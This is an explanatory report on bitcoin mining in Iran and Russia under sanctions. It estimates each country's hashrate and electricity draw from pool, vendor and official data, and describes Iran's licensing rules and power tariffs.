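# Cryptocurrency mining in Iran and Russia as evidence of large compute sites under sanctions

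## How bitcoin mining works and why sanctioned states host it

Bitcoin is a digital currency that no bank or government issues. Thousands of computers around the world hold copies of its public ledger of transactions, the blockchain. Mining means adding new entries, called blocks, to that ledger, and whoever adds a block receives newly created bitcoin as a reward. Mining uses a lot of electricity. In December 2025, the whole network was consuming it at a rate of about 190 terawatt-hours a year, an average draw of nearly 22 gigawatts, according to preliminary Cambridge research reported in TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix* (2026).

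Iran and Russia have both hosted large amounts of bitcoin mining while foreign governments shut them out of much of the world's banking and technology trade. The work mining machines do and the cost of running them help explain why they went there.

### What a mining machine does

A mining machine adds an arbitrary number (the nonce) to the data of a proposed block and puts the result through a hash function, a formula whose output nobody can predict without doing the calculation. If the output falls below a certain target, the block is valid and the miner collects the reward. Otherwise the machine tries another nonce. Failed attempts don't make the next one more likely to succeed. A winning answer can be checked immediately, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* (2026).

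Hashrate is the number of guesses per second. It is usually measured in terahashes per second (TH/s), each a trillion guesses per second, or exahashes per second (EH/s), which are a million times larger. On 27 November 2026 the network ran at about 1,039 EH/s, according to BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026). At ten minutes per block, the network makes roughly 620 billion trillion guesses for each block.

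The bitcoin software keeps the time between blocks at roughly ten minutes by adjusting the difficulty of the puzzle. Every 2,016 blocks, it compares the time those blocks took with the intended 14 days. The batch that ended on 27 November took 13.0 days, so the difficulty rose by 7.61%. Each block currently pays 3.125 bitcoin, and transaction fees add less than 1% to that. Miners worldwide therefore share about 450 new bitcoin a day, and adding machines does not increase the total. Existing mines earn less when a new one opens in Siberia, for example, and a little more when another mine stops running.

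In bitcoin's first years, people mined on ordinary computers, then on graphics cards. Since 2013 they have used ASICs (application-specific integrated circuits), chips that can only do the hashing calculation used in mining. This specialization makes them fast and energy-efficient at hashing, but they can't be used to train AI models.

Even a good machine makes only a tiny share of the network's guesses. At 100 trillion guesses per second, it would take about 200 years, on average, to find a block alone, so miners join pools. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025), the pool's server sends each machine a block to work on, the machine sends back near-misses that prove it has been guessing, and the pool divides its winnings according to how many near-misses each member has submitted. This involves little data, so a mine needs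 only a modest internet connection, along with electricity and a building that keeps the rain off and lets the heat out. The connection also leaves a trace, because the internet address from which each miner connects is visible to the pool's server.

### From hashrate to megawatts

Mining machines are rated by their hashrate and their efficiency, which is the electricity they use per unit of hashing. Efficiency is measured in joules per terahash (J/TH), and lower is better. The Congressional Research Service lists an old machine, the Antminer S9, at 14 terahashes per second (TH/s) and 1,372 watts, or 98 J/TH. A much newer water-cooled model from the same family runs at 255 TH/s on 5,304 watts, or about 21 J/TH.

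Since a watt is a joule per second, the power that a mine draws follows directly:

power (watts) = hashrate (TH/s) × efficiency (J/TH)

At a site with 1 EH/s (a million TH/s) of hashrate, machines that average 30 J/TH draw 30 million watts, or 30 megawatts (MW). The site might have 10,000 machines of 100 TH/s each. The old S9s would need 98 MW for the same hashrate. Fans, pumps and other overheads add to this, and estimates collected by the Congressional Research Service allow between 1% and 20% for them.

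The same formula can convert a country's mining electricity use into an estimate of its hashrate, or its hashrate into an estimate of electricity use. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance used it to estimate consumption worldwide. It surveyed 49 mining firms, which together ran nearly half of the network, and found that they used an average of 28.2 J/TH in June 2024. Multiplied by a network hashrate of 559 EH/s, this gave 138 terawatt-hours a year. A separate model, which estimates the mix of machines in use based on which would be profitable to run, gave 137.

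The efficiency figure is the weak point of the estimate. Individual firms in the survey ranged from 18 to 71 joules per terahash (J/TH), and the researchers say their sample has too many American firms and too few Russian ones. For a country whose miners do not answer surveys, analysts must assume an efficiency, and assuming 40 J/TH when the true figure is 20 doubles the estimated megawatts.

### Why the machines never stop, and why the cheapest power wins

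A miner pays for a machine once and earns from it only while it is guessing. The machine loses value even when idle, because other miners keep adding newer ones and its share of the fixed daily reward shrinks. It therefore makes sense to run the machine day and night as long as mining earns more than the electricity costs, which makes the electrical load as steady as an aluminium smelter's.

Mining does not require uninterrupted power. A machine that loses power for an hour loses only that hour's income, because it has no work in progress to lose. Mines can cut their consumption faster than most other large users, and in Texas the grid operator pays some of them to do so. The firms in the Cambridge survey reported 888 gigawatt-hours of such reductions in 2023.

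Mining revenue depends on the hashprice, which is the revenue per unit of hashrate per day. CoinLab's *Bitcoin hashprice explained* calculates it by adding the new coins and the fees in a block, multiplying by the number of blocks per day, dividing by the network's hashrate, and multiplying by the price of bitcoin. On 30 November 2026 the hashprice was about $25.70 a day for each petahash per second (PH/s, a thousand TH/s). Apart from pool fees, it is the same for every miner, but costs differ. Among the surveyed firms, electricity made up more than 80% of cash running costs.

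Combining the hashprice with the power formula gives the electricity price at which a machine stops paying for its own power:

| Efficiency | Electricity used per PH/s per day | Break-even electricity price |
|---|---|---|
| 15 J/TH | 360 kWh | 7.1 cents per kWh |
| 20 J/TH | 480 kWh | 5.4 cents per kWh |
| 30 J/TH | 720 kWh | 3.6 cents per kWh |
| 45 J/TH | 1,080 kWh | 2.4 cents per kWh |

The median firm in the Cambridge survey paid 4.5 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2024. At that price, a 30 J/TH machine, which was among the best on sale in 2020, now loses money. Luxor, a mining services company, put the break-even point at about 25 J/TH in the spring of 2026, according to Cointelegraph's *Hashrate di Bitcoin in Iran sceso del 77% durante ultimo trimestre*. But a 30 J/TH machine is still profitable at one or two cents. Miners therefore have a reason to move old hardware to wherever power is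 cheapest, and it can keep running there for years after miners elsewhere have scrapped theirs.

Bitcoin miners have been under severe financial pressure in 2026. The investment firm CoinShares calculated that publicly listed miners spent an average of about $75,500 in cash to produce one bitcoin in the second quarter, and the price at the end of that quarter was $58,400, according to Asianet Newsable's *Bitcoin Mining Faces A Shakeout*. Several of those companies are leaving the business. A miner can afford to stay if it has a subsidised tariff, an electricity price that the state holds below the cost of supply.

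Mining companies can also set up beside a power source more easily than most heavy industry can, because they have no product to ship and need no port. In Texas and North Dakota, companies have put mobile mines beside gas wells where the gas would otherwise stay in the ground. Economists call such gas stranded because it has value as fuel but no affordable way to reach a buyer.

### Turning fuel into money that can be spent abroad

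Sanctions can also strand fuel. In 2018 the United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran and reimposed sanctions on Iranian oil, shipping and banking. Western governments have sanctioned Russia since it annexed Crimea in 2014, and far more heavily since it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. After the invasion, they froze much of the Russian central bank's reserves, cut large Russian banks off from the SWIFT payment-messaging system, restricted exports of advanced chips to Russia and later limited trade in its oil.

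Sanctions of this kind deter buyers from an energy exporter and make it hard for the remaining buyers to pay, because banks refuse to handle the money. They helped shrink Iran's economy by 5.4% in 2018 and 7.6% in 2019, according to the Middle East Institute, which also puts part of the blame on domestic mismanagement.

Mining gets around both obstacles. A power station burns the gas or oil inside the country, so nobody has to ship it abroad or risk a fine for buying it. The miner receives bitcoin at an address they control, without going through a bank, and the software that issues it does not check where they are. The coins can then be used to pay any foreign supplier who accepts them.

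The blockchain analytics firm Elliptic made this argument about Iran in a May 2021 study, which Reuters summarised in The Algemeiner's *Iran Uses Crypto Mining to Lessen Impact of Sanctions, Study Finds* (2021). Elliptic estimated that Iran did about 4.5% of the world's bitcoin mining and earned close to $1 billion a year from it. Generating the electricity would take the equivalent of about 10 million barrels of crude oil a year, or about 4% of Iran's 2020 oil exports. Elliptic concluded that the Iranian state was "effectively selling its energy reserves on the global markets" through bitcoin.

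Elliptic estimated that income from Cambridge data on where miners were, which ended in April 2020, and a January 2021 statement by Iran's state power company that miners were using up to 600 MW. Using 600 MW all year takes 5.3 terawatt-hours. Generating that from 10 million barrels of oil means turning about 31% of the oil's heat into electricity, which is ordinary for an oil-fired plant, so the figures are consistent. Iran International's *Iran Uses Crypto Mining To Lessen Impact Of Sanctions, Study Finds* reports Elliptic's estimate alongside a lower one that Iranian officials had given, $660 million a year. A figure between the two is probably fair for early 2021.

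Elliptic's numbers imply that mining earned about $100 of bitcoin per barrel's worth of fuel, or 19 cents per kilowatt-hour, but it now earns much less. Since Elliptic's estimate, the reward per block has halved and the network has grown about sevenfold. With machines that average 30 J/TH, the same 600 MW would power 20 EH/s and earn roughly $190 million a year at the hashprice of late November 2026. That is $19 a barrel, before the cost of the machines. Newer machines at 15 J/TH would double it. Mining is still a way to export energy, but a country that can sell its oil, even at a steep discount, would now do better to sell it.

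According to *Iran and cryptocurrency* (Lob, 2022), Iran recognised mining as a legal industry in 2019, and since 2020 it has required licensed miners to sell their coins to the central bank, which uses them to pay for imports. In August 2022 the country placed its first official import order in cryptocurrency, worth $10 million. The order shows that this way of paying for imports works, though it was worth only about a hundredth of the yearly income that Elliptic had estimated. Miners who stay outside the licensing system can keep their coins, and Lob notes that Iranians also use cryptocurrency to move money out of the country. In those cases the state supplies the cheap power and somebody else gets the foreign currency. Changes in bitcoin's price also make it harder for a government to pay for large shipments with it. Between 14 and 27 November 2026, the price fell from $64,115 to $59,864,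 according to BTC Mining Markets.

Elliptic described Iran as short of cash "but with a surplus of oil and natural gas". That surplus of fuel does not mean Iran has spare electricity. *How Iran’s Cryptocurrency Gamble Empowers the Revolutionary Guards and Drains the State*, published by the Middle East Forum, an American advocacy group hostile to the Iranian government, reports seasonal shortfalls of up to 15,000 MW in the cold months and 25,000 MW in the hot ones. The group has an interest in making the shortages look severe, but if the grid is short at all, electricity used for mining in July is unavailable to factories and households, and its real cost is far above the tariff. Elliptic's argument holds for gas that would otherwise be burned off at the wellhead and for mild months when power plants stand idle, but not for the summer peak.

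The export argument is weaker for Russia, which has kept selling large quantities of oil under sanctions. Russia attracts miners more because it has cheap electricity in places far from any foreign customer.

In both Iran and Russia, people found the power, imported thousands of specialised foreign computers, and ran them day and night despite sanctions meant to make this hard. Governments that now restrict the sale of AI accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models, have a practical interest in how they did it and what it shows about a sanctioned state's ability to run other large computing facilities.

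## How much mining Iran and Russia host, and how anyone knows

Anyone can calculate the average number of guesses the whole bitcoin network makes per second from the difficulty of the puzzle and the time between blocks, which are both public. But blocks don't record which country they came from, so a country's share is always an estimate. Estimates of Iran's share since 2021 range from about 0.1% to about 8%. Recent estimates of Russia's share are much closer together, mostly between 13% and 17%.

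Even the worldwide total is uncertain over short periods, because miners find blocks by chance. The network finds about 144 blocks on an average day, give or take 12 (the square root of 144), so an estimate from one day's blocks is typically off by about 8%. Over 30 days the error falls to about 1.5%. This error affects any attempt to measure a country's mining by how far the total drops when that country goes offline.

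### Locating miners by internet address

The best-known country figures come from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which gets its data from mining pools. Each cooperating pool sorts its miners' internet addresses by country, adds up the hashrate for each country, and sends Cambridge the totals without the addresses. The researchers check these totals against public data on the pool's output, combine the pools, and scale the result up to the whole network.

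Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology* lists three assumptions behind the map:

- The internet addresses of mine operators accurately show where the hashrate is.
- The cooperating pools are a representative sample of the whole network.
- The regional data that some pools supply represent the whole of the country concerned.

The regional assumption matters little for Iran and Russia because it affects only the breakdowns of China and the United States, but the other two assumptions matter a lot. At most four pools took part at any time (BTC.com, Poolin, ViaBTC and Foundry), and together they covered 32% to 38% of the network from September 2019 to January 2022, when the published series ends. Most of them once had their headquarters in China. Cambridge argues that the sample is more representative than this suggests, because the pools' low fees also attracted many foreign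 miners.

Addresses can mislead because a miner can connect through a virtual private network (VPN) or another proxy, so that the pool receives the address of a server elsewhere that passes the traffic on. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022), the map gave Germany 3.06% of the world's hashrate and Ireland 1.97% in January 2022, although the researchers knew of no meaningful mining in either country. Those shares put more than 9 EH/s in the wrong place, about 40 times what the map showed in Iran that month. The Centre marks both countries with an asterisk and a warning.

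The best public method may have missed a large part of the world's mining for two months in 2021. China's government banned mining that June, and the country's reported hashrate fell to practically zero in July and August. In September it rose to 30.47 EH/s, or 22.29% of the world total. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance doubts that anyone could have found or built hidden sites for that many machines in a month. It thinks it more likely that many miners never stopped, but hid their location behind foreign proxies until they felt confident enough to use Chinese ones.

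The researchers still expect proxies to cause only moderate errors most of the time. A distant connection costs a miner money, because a block that arrives late can lose to a rival's and earn nothing. Miners therefore prefer nearby servers unless they have a political reason to hide. This is a much better reason to trust the figure for Canada than the one for Iran, where unlicensed miners hide from their own government and any miner might want to hide from a pool that enforces American sanctions.

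The map got a rough test in January 2022, when Kazakhstan's government shut down the internet and cut miners off from their pools. Tully reported in *Kazakhstan internet shutdown sheds light on a big Bitcoin mining mystery* (2022) that the worldwide hashrate fell by about 12%, while Cambridge had put Kazakhstan's share at 18%. Short-term hashrate readings vary by several percentage points by chance alone, so the two numbers don't clearly conflict. The map at least had the right order of magnitude for a country where mining was legal and most miners had less need to hide.

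### Why the last Cambridge figures for Iran and Russia are doubtful

Between August 2021 and January 2022, Iran's share of hashrate on the Cambridge map fell from 3.11% (3.75 EH/s) to 0.12% (0.23 EH/s). Even if every machine behind that 0.23 EH/s had been an old Antminer S9, which uses 98 J/TH, together they would have drawn only about 23 MW. A year earlier, Iran's state power company had said miners were using up to 600 MW.

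Some of the fall may be real, but the sample also changed. ViaBTC stopped supplying data after November 2021, so if Iranian miners favoured that pool, most of them would have disappeared from the data even if they kept mining. The sample also covers only a third of the network, so an estimate of 0.23 EH/s is based on about 0.08 EH/s of observed hashrate, equivalent to fewer than 800 machines of 100 TH/s each. One large farm that changed its pool or its proxy could account for much of the fall.

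Elliptic's estimate of 4.5% for early 2021 is more consistent with the power company's statement. The Cambridge figures for the United States imply a total network hashrate of about 149 EH/s in January 2021, so 4.5% would be 6.7 EH/s. Using 600 MW to produce that hashrate works out to 89 J/TH, close to the efficiency of an S9. The estimate and the power figure are therefore compatible if Iran was running mostly old machines, but this does not independently confirm the estimate, because Elliptic had used both the Cambridge map and the power figure.

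Russia's share on the same map fell from 11.23% to 4.66%, which surprised the Cambridge researchers, who had expected miners leaving China to move to Russia. Russia's hashrate also fell, from 13.56 to 8.74 EH/s, so growth in other countries does not fully explain the lower share. The researchers suggest that the Russian central bank's campaign to outlaw mining had scared people off. Alternatively, some of the hashrate attributed to Russia in August 2021 may have belonged to Chinese miners using Russian proxies, who went back to Chinese addresses in September. The published data do not distinguish between these explanations.

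### Luxor's quarterly estimates

Luxor, an American mining services company, publishes a newer set of country estimates through its data site, Hashrate Index. The site's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026) describes the method as a weighted blend of data from mining pools, machine sales and the adoption of firmware, the software that runs on the machines. Luxor sells services in all three areas, so it can compare where miners log in with where the machines went.

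Farahani, Harper and colleagues explain in *2024 Year in Review* why Luxor wanted an alternative to the Cambridge map. They say the Cambridge data consists of the IP addresses from which customers open their pool accounts, which may be far from the mine. Someone in Dubai with machines in Siberia would then count as a miner in Dubai. Cambridge instead describes the data as the IP addresses of operators that connect to the pools' servers. If Luxor is right about what the pools collect, the map would misplace some mines even when their owners aren't trying to hide them.

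Outsiders cannot repeat Luxor's calculation, because the data are proprietary and the company fills gaps with "best estimates". Its figures are also less precise than they look. Luxor gave Russia 15.625% at the end of 2024, which is exactly 125 divided by 800, so it had evidently estimated Russia at about 125 EH/s and rounded the network to 800. American sanctions also bar Luxor from doing ordinary business with Iranian customers, so it can learn little about Iran directly from its own sales and services.

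| Date | Estimate by | Russia | Iran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2021 | Elliptic | – | 4.5% |
| August 2021 | Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance | 11.23% (13.56 EH/s) | 3.11% (3.75 EH/s) |
| January 2022 | Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance | 4.66% (8.74 EH/s) | 0.12% (0.23 EH/s) |
| End of 2024 | Luxor | 15.6% (125 EH/s) | – |
| Q4 2025 | Luxor | 15.5% (160 EH/s) | – |
| Q1 2026 | Luxor | 16.4% (175 EH/s) | about 0.8% (9 EH/s) |
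| Q2 2026 | Luxor | 16.9% (170 EH/s) | about 0.2% (2 EH/s) |
| Q3 2026 | Luxor | 17.2% (162 EH/s) | about 0.2% (2 EH/s) |

The figure for the fourth quarter of 2025 comes from Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025), and the 2026 figures come from Philpot (2026) in the same quarterly series. Iran's 9 EH/s was its level before American and Israeli strikes in late February 2026, after which its mining collapsed. A further Luxor update on 5 October put the whole network at about 941 EH/s, almost the same as the quarter before, according to In Bitcoin We Trust's *Bitcoin Miners Built an Empire. AI Wants the Power*.

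The table is not one continuous series, because the estimator and the method changed. Between January 2022 and the end of 2024, Russia's estimated hashrate grew about 14-fold while the network's grew roughly fourfold. Russian mining probably did expand quickly, but some of the estimated growth may come from those changes or from a January 2022 figure that was too low.

In Luxor's own figures, Russia's hashrate fell in 2026, but its share rose because the rest of the network shrank faster. Philpot's statement that Russia "continues to give up share" contradicts these published figures.

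Luxor also estimates that China still hosts about 115 EH/s, or 12.2% of the network, five years after it banned mining. At 20 to 25 J/TH, that would take 2.3 to 2.9 GW. Hashrate Index calls these operations underground and semi-tolerated, so local officials presumably know about many of them.

### Iran's officials count devices and megawatts

Iranian officials base their estimates on electricity use and machine counts, and their numbers are much larger. ForkLog's *Nearly 400,000 Illegal ASIC Miners Discovered in Iran* cites a figure of 427,000 mining devices in the country, more than 95% of them unlicensed. Akbar Hasan Beklu, the head of Tehran province's electricity distribution company, said the unlicensed farms draw more than 1,400 MW around the clock.

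Dividing the power by the number of devices gives about 3.3 kW each, which is reasonable for a fairly modern machine. Dividing the power by an assumed efficiency of 30 J/TH gives the hashrate:

1,400,000,000 W ÷ 30 J/TH ≈ 47,000,000 TH/s = 47 EH/s

That would be more than 4% of the network and five times Luxor's pre-war estimate of 9 EH/s, which would need only 270 MW at the same efficiency.

Other official figures are higher still. In July 2025 Mohammad Allahdad, a deputy director of the state power company Tavanir, said that mining was using nearly 2,000 MW, about 5% of Iran's electricity consumption, according to Iran International's *Crypto mining accounts for up to 20% of Iran's power shortage* (2025). Iran International also reported that national consumption fell by 2,400 MW when the government cut internet access during that summer's conflict with Israel, and that Tavanir attributed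 the drop to more than 900,000 illegal machines shutting down. The drop equals about 2.7 kW per machine and exceeds Tavanir's own estimate for all mining. Offices and factories also close during a war, so mining is unlikely to account for all of it.

Allahdad cited a fall in the worldwide hashrate as supporting evidence. Reports had put the fall at between 5% and 12%, and Marin Consult's *What percentage of the world's mining is related to Iran?* quotes Allahdad as calling 12% very large given a load drop of 2,400 MW. At 30 J/TH, 2,400 MW corresponds to 80 EH/s, roughly 9% of the network at the time, so the two observations look consistent. But the fall is weak evidence about Iran, because chance moves a single day's reading by 8% and a week's by 3%, and American miners also cut back in summer. Farahani and colleagues attribute a dip in 2024 to a Texas grid programme.

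Luxor estimated Iran's hashrate in mid-2025 at 7 EH/s. To draw 2,400 MW at that hashrate, Iran's machines would have to average more than 340 J/TH, about three and a half times as much as an Antminer S9. No plausible mix of machines is that inefficient, so at least one of the two figures is badly wrong.

### What could close the gap

The 1,400 MW claim is less extreme, and several explanations could each account for part of its distance from Luxor's 9 EH/s.

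Old machines alone probably don't explain the mismatch between 1,400 MW and 9 EH/s. The two figures would match only if machines averaged about 156 J/TH, but even if every machine in Iran were an S9, 1,400 MW would produce 14 EH/s. An S9 also draws less than half of the 3.3 kW per device that the official figures imply.

The device count alone fits Luxor's estimate surprisingly well. A fleet of 427,000 S9s would produce 6 EH/s and draw about 590 MW, and adding some newer machines would raise the hashrate to 9 EH/s. An official who multiplied a count of mostly old devices by the power rating of a new one would get more than twice the actual power draw. This is a guess, but it would explain why only the count looks plausible.

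A shutdown in China provides another way to convert Iran's device count into hashrate. In December 2025, around 400,000 machines went offline in Xinjiang, and Luxor lowered its estimate for China by 20 EH/s, according to Philpot. That is about 50 TH/s per machine. At the same rate, Iran's 427,000 devices would produce about 21 EH/s, more than twice Luxor's estimate for Iran.

Some of the counted machines may also have been off, which is common when mining pays badly. Philpot estimated that 252 EH/s of machines sat idle worldwide in the second quarter of 2026, equal to a quarter of what was running. Idle machines could explain a high device count with a low hashrate, but not 1,400 MW of continuous demand, unless that figure is the machines' combined power rating rather than a measurement.

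Hidden addresses have the opposite effect, making Luxor's number too low. If Iran had 47 EH/s, Luxor must have credited about 38 EH/s of it, nearly 4% of the network, to other countries. An error of this size is possible, since the Cambridge map wrongly placed at least 5% of the network in Germany and Ireland alone. Luxor's sales and firmware data might reveal such a mistake in Norway, but they would be little help in a country where Luxor cannot trade.

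The 2026 war makes the full 47 EH/s hard to believe, however. Proxies do not affect the worldwide total, because the network counts a block wherever it comes from. Luxor's 30-day average of that total fell by 62 EH/s between the first and second quarters of 2026, and Luxor attributed 25 of that to the United States. If Iran had started with 47 EH/s and lost the proportion Luxor reports for it, it would have lost about 37. Those two declines would account for the whole 62, leaving none for Russia, China, Kazakhstan or anyone else, at a time when low prices were forcing miners everywhere to switch off. This argument is not conclusive, because the total is subject to random error and hidden Iranian machines may have kept running, but it counts against the higher estimates.

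Two smaller corrections also lower the bitcoin hashrate implied by the official power figure. Some of the power goes to cooling, and some may go to machines that mine other coins, since officials talk about cryptocurrency mining in general.

Officials also have a motive to exaggerate illegal mining, because they can blame it for blackouts that the power company would otherwise have to explain. *Power outages rekindle controversies over Bitcoin mining in Iran* (Sinaiee, 2024) reports that experts put more of the blame on dilapidated power plants and a failure to store enough fuel for the winter. Unlicensed miners do not register their machines, so any national count of these machines relies on inference.

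Iran seems most likely to have hosted 10 to 20 EH/s before the war, or 1% to 2% of the network. At an average of 50 J/TH, which assumes a mix of older and newer machines, that would draw 500 to 1,000 MW. This range is above Luxor's estimate and below the officials' claims, and the true figure could be higher or lower. Estimates for the United States are similarly uncertain. *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024), from the US Energy Information Administration, estimated that mining probably used between 0.6% and 2.3% of US electricity, nearly a fourfold range.

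### The 4.2% figure and other numbers in circulation

Many articles say that Iran has about 4.2% of the world's bitcoin mining. One, on the site of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, ranks Iran fifth, behind the United States, Kazakhstan, Russia and Canada. The same four countries had the largest shares, in the same order, in Cambridge's figures for August 2021, when China briefly appeared to have no mining. By early 2026, Luxor ranked Kazakhstan ninth, with 2.1%, so the MEXC ranking seems to be years out of date. The 4.2% also does not match Cambridge's figure for Iran in August 2021, which was 3.11%.

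The officials' 1,400 MW is close to matching the 4.2% share only if mining machines are assumed to use about 30 J/TH. At that efficiency, 1,400 MW gives 47 EH/s, or 4.4% of the network at its size in early 2026. The same power gives 3.3% at 40 J/TH and 2.2% at 60 J/TH. There is no sign that anyone measured the 4.2% independently, so it should not count as a second piece of evidence.

The lowest figure in circulation comes from an Iranian cryptocurrency expert, quoted by Sinaiee, who wrote in December 2024 that Iran's share had dropped below 0.1%. The expert claimed that the blockchain shows every country's share, which it does not. The number may come from Cambridge's estimate of 0.12%, which was almost three years old by then. Sinaiee also reports that Iran's share appeared to be around 8%, based on industry ministry figures from September 2022 for bitcoins mined legally and illegally. That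 share is more than 60 times the Cambridge estimate from eight months earlier.

### Russia's share in gigawatts

For Russia the same sum gives a more useful answer. The main unknown is the efficiency of the machines. At the end of 2025 the worldwide network was drawing nearly 22 GW and running at about 1,066 EH/s, which works out at roughly 20 J/TH. Russia's machines are probably somewhat older than average, given its cheap power, so 20 to 25 J/TH is a fair assumption. Luxor's 162 EH/s then implies:

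162,000,000 TH/s × 20 to 25 J/TH ≈ 3.2 to 4.1 GW

That is 28 to 36 terawatt-hours a year. If the machines are older and average 30 J/TH, the draw rises to 4.9 GW.

*Russia Ranks Second in Global Mining, But Positions Are Weakening* (www1.ru, 2026) reports that Russia's Industrial Mining Association, a trade body, put the country's share at between 13% and 17% in early 2026, depending on the method. Given the network's size at the time, that would be 139 to 181 EH/s, or 2.8 to 4.5 GW at the same efficiencies. The association's range agrees fairly well with Luxor's estimate. However, the Russian company Promminer gave 15.5% for the end of 2025, exactly Luxor's figure for that quarter, so the association's range and Luxor's estimate may not be fully independent.

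Russia's electricity use for mining has probably changed much less than its hashrate. Luxor estimated the country's hashrate at 125 EH/s at the end of 2024. At 28 J/TH, the average efficiency in Cambridge's 2024 survey, that would have required 3.5 GW, which is within the range for 2026. Hashrate has risen 30% since then, but replacing old machines with more efficient ones could account for the whole increase without any new power connections.

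## Where Iran's mines are and who supplies their power

Most of Iran's mines draw electricity from the national grid, which the state power company, Tavanir, runs. A small licensed sector pays a special tariff far above the rates for homes and factories. Unlicensed miners use subsidised or unbilled power, and estimates of their share of Iranian mining range from about half to more than 95%.

### How a mine gets a licence

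When Iran's cabinet legalised mining in August 2019, it put the industry ministry in charge of permits. Bitcoin Magazine's *State Document Reveals Details of Iran's Cryptocurrency Mining Regulations* describes the ministry's draft rules. A ministry official, Alireza Hadi, explained the process in 2020 in Mehr News' *۵۸۴ جواز تاسیس استخراج رمز ارز صادر شد*, from a semi-official Iranian agency. It has three steps:

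1. The applicant registers on a government website with a business plan and details of the machines, which must draw at least 30 kW in total. That is about nine modern machines.
2. The ministry issues an establishment permit. The applicant can then find land, arrange a power connection with the energy ministry, and buy and install the machines.
3. When the site is ready, the owner declares the number, make and power consumption of the machines, and the ministry issues an operating licence.

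Hadi counted about 790 applications, 584 establishment permits and only 14 operating licences. Thirteen of the 14 were in free trade or special economic zones, where customs and tax rules are lighter. In August 2020 Hadi gave totals of 646 establishment permits and two operating licences in Mehr News' *آغاز فرایند خوداظهاری مشخصات ماینرهای وارداتی در سامانه بهینیاب*. The later count may leave out the zones. By then the ministry allowed mines only in industrial parks, free trade zones and new power plants, and an establishment permit lapsed after six months unless the builder could show physical progress.

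Omid Alavi, chairman of the Iran Blockchain Association, blamed the energy ministry for the bottleneck. He said 3,000 people had registered by the time the industry ministry stopped taking applications in June 2021, but only 30 to 40 received permission to set up a farm and fewer than ten got one running (Mehr News, *بانک مرکزی صلاحیت تهیه آئیننامه استخراج رمزارز را ندارد*). Alavi also headed a mining company and wanted cheaper power. Tavanir counted 50 working sites that year, but even if that count is right, only about one applicant in sixty ended up mining legally.

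The industry ministry still regulates mining under a framework Iran approved in January 2025, while the central bank regulates payments, according to Tabnak's *تنظیمگری رمزارزها تعیین تکلیف شد*. Hadi Sefidmou, a Tavanir official, says in ILNA's *برنامه برای شناسایی بیش از ۵۰۰ هزار ماینر غیرمجاز* that mining is still legal with a permit, but that Tavanir cuts power to licensed sites every year from late May to late September.

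### What licensed power costs

Before August 2019, miners paid the subsidised industrial tariff, which Bitcoin Magazine puts at under two cents per kilowatt-hour. One Chinese miner who moved 3,000 machines to Iran that year reported paying 0.6 cents, according to CoinDesk's *Inside Iran's Onslaught on Bitcoin Mining* (January 2021).

The cabinet's 2019 decision tied the miners' price to the average price at which Iran exports electricity. In 2020 Hadi gave the base rate as about 964 toman per kilowatt-hour (a toman is ten rials). Miners paid half of that for eight months of the year and double for the four months of highest demand. For a machine that runs all year, the two adjustments cancel out:

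(8 × 482 + 4 × 1,928) ÷ 12 = 964 toman

CoinDesk reported a price rise from 482 to 1,930 rials, but these numbers match the two seasonal rates in toman, so the article seems to have mistaken toman for rials and a seasonal difference for a price rise.

Ordinary customers paid about 75 toman, based on a statement by the power industry's spokesman, Mostafa Rajabi Mashhadi, in Mehr News' *تامین برق رمز ارزها بدون اختصاص یارانه انرژی*, that 600 toman was eight times what the industry charged its customers for electricity. Factories paid less than one cent per kilowatt-hour in January 2021, while licensed miners paid four to nine cents, according to TRT World. Farms also receive subsidised power, and ILNA reports that the government plans to review the permits of farms and factories that use it for mining.

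Licensed miners can avoid the national grid by using a new small gas-fired plant, but they don't get subsidised fuel for it. Rajabi Mashhadi said the gas would cost 70% of the export price and that the plant could not connect to the grid. Miners can also buy power from new renewable plants, which may connect to the grid.

The table shows how much the tariff matters for a single machine. It uses Tavanir's average machine, which consumes 2,650 kWh a month, or 31,800 kWh a year. The 2020 electricity prices are converted at 23,000 toman to the dollar, roughly the open-market rate in January 2021. Income for early 2021 is 19 cents per kilowatt-hour, as Elliptic's estimates imply. The last row uses the same electricity prices but the hashprice of late November 2026 and an efficiency of 30 J/TH.

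| | Licensed | Unlicensed, at the ordinary price |
|---|---|---|
| Price per kWh | 964 toman (4.2 cents) | 75 toman (0.3 cents) |
| Electricity bill per year | $1,330 | $100 |
| Income after electricity, early 2021 | $4,710 | $5,940 |
| Income after electricity, late 2026 hashprice | –$200 | $1,030 |

In early 2021 a licensed miner could pay the tariff and still make a good profit, though an unlicensed miner kept about a quarter more. At today's low mining returns, the same tariff turns a profit into a loss. In 2020, when a recent fall in Bitcoin's price had made mining at the official rate unprofitable, Hadi said that the high tariff might push some people towards unauthorised power.

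The last row is only an illustration, because the tariff has probably changed since 2020. It also leaves out the summer shutdown, when licensed miners are offline for the four months with the highest tariff. At the lower seasonal rate of 482 toman, the licensed machine would net about $310 in eight months. The unlicensed machine would still net more than three times as much by running all year, and one that bypasses the meter would net slightly more than that.

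The government has offered discounts to make licences more attractive. Rajabi Mashhadi said in January 2021 that licensed miners could cut their power costs by more than 30% if they used Iranian mining pools and drew their power from the high-voltage network, according to Mehr News' *متعهد به تامین برق مراکز مجاز رمز ارز هستیم*. Even after a 30% discount, the licensed price would have been nine times the ordinary price.

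Unlicensed miners risk losing their machines. On 2 December 2026 Iran's parliament approved an article that would also fine them and charge them the export tariff for the power they had used, according to IRIB News' *استخراج غیرمجاز رمزارز؛ از جریمه چندبرابری تا حبس*. Whether that deters them depends on how often inspectors find them.

### The central bank's claim on the coins

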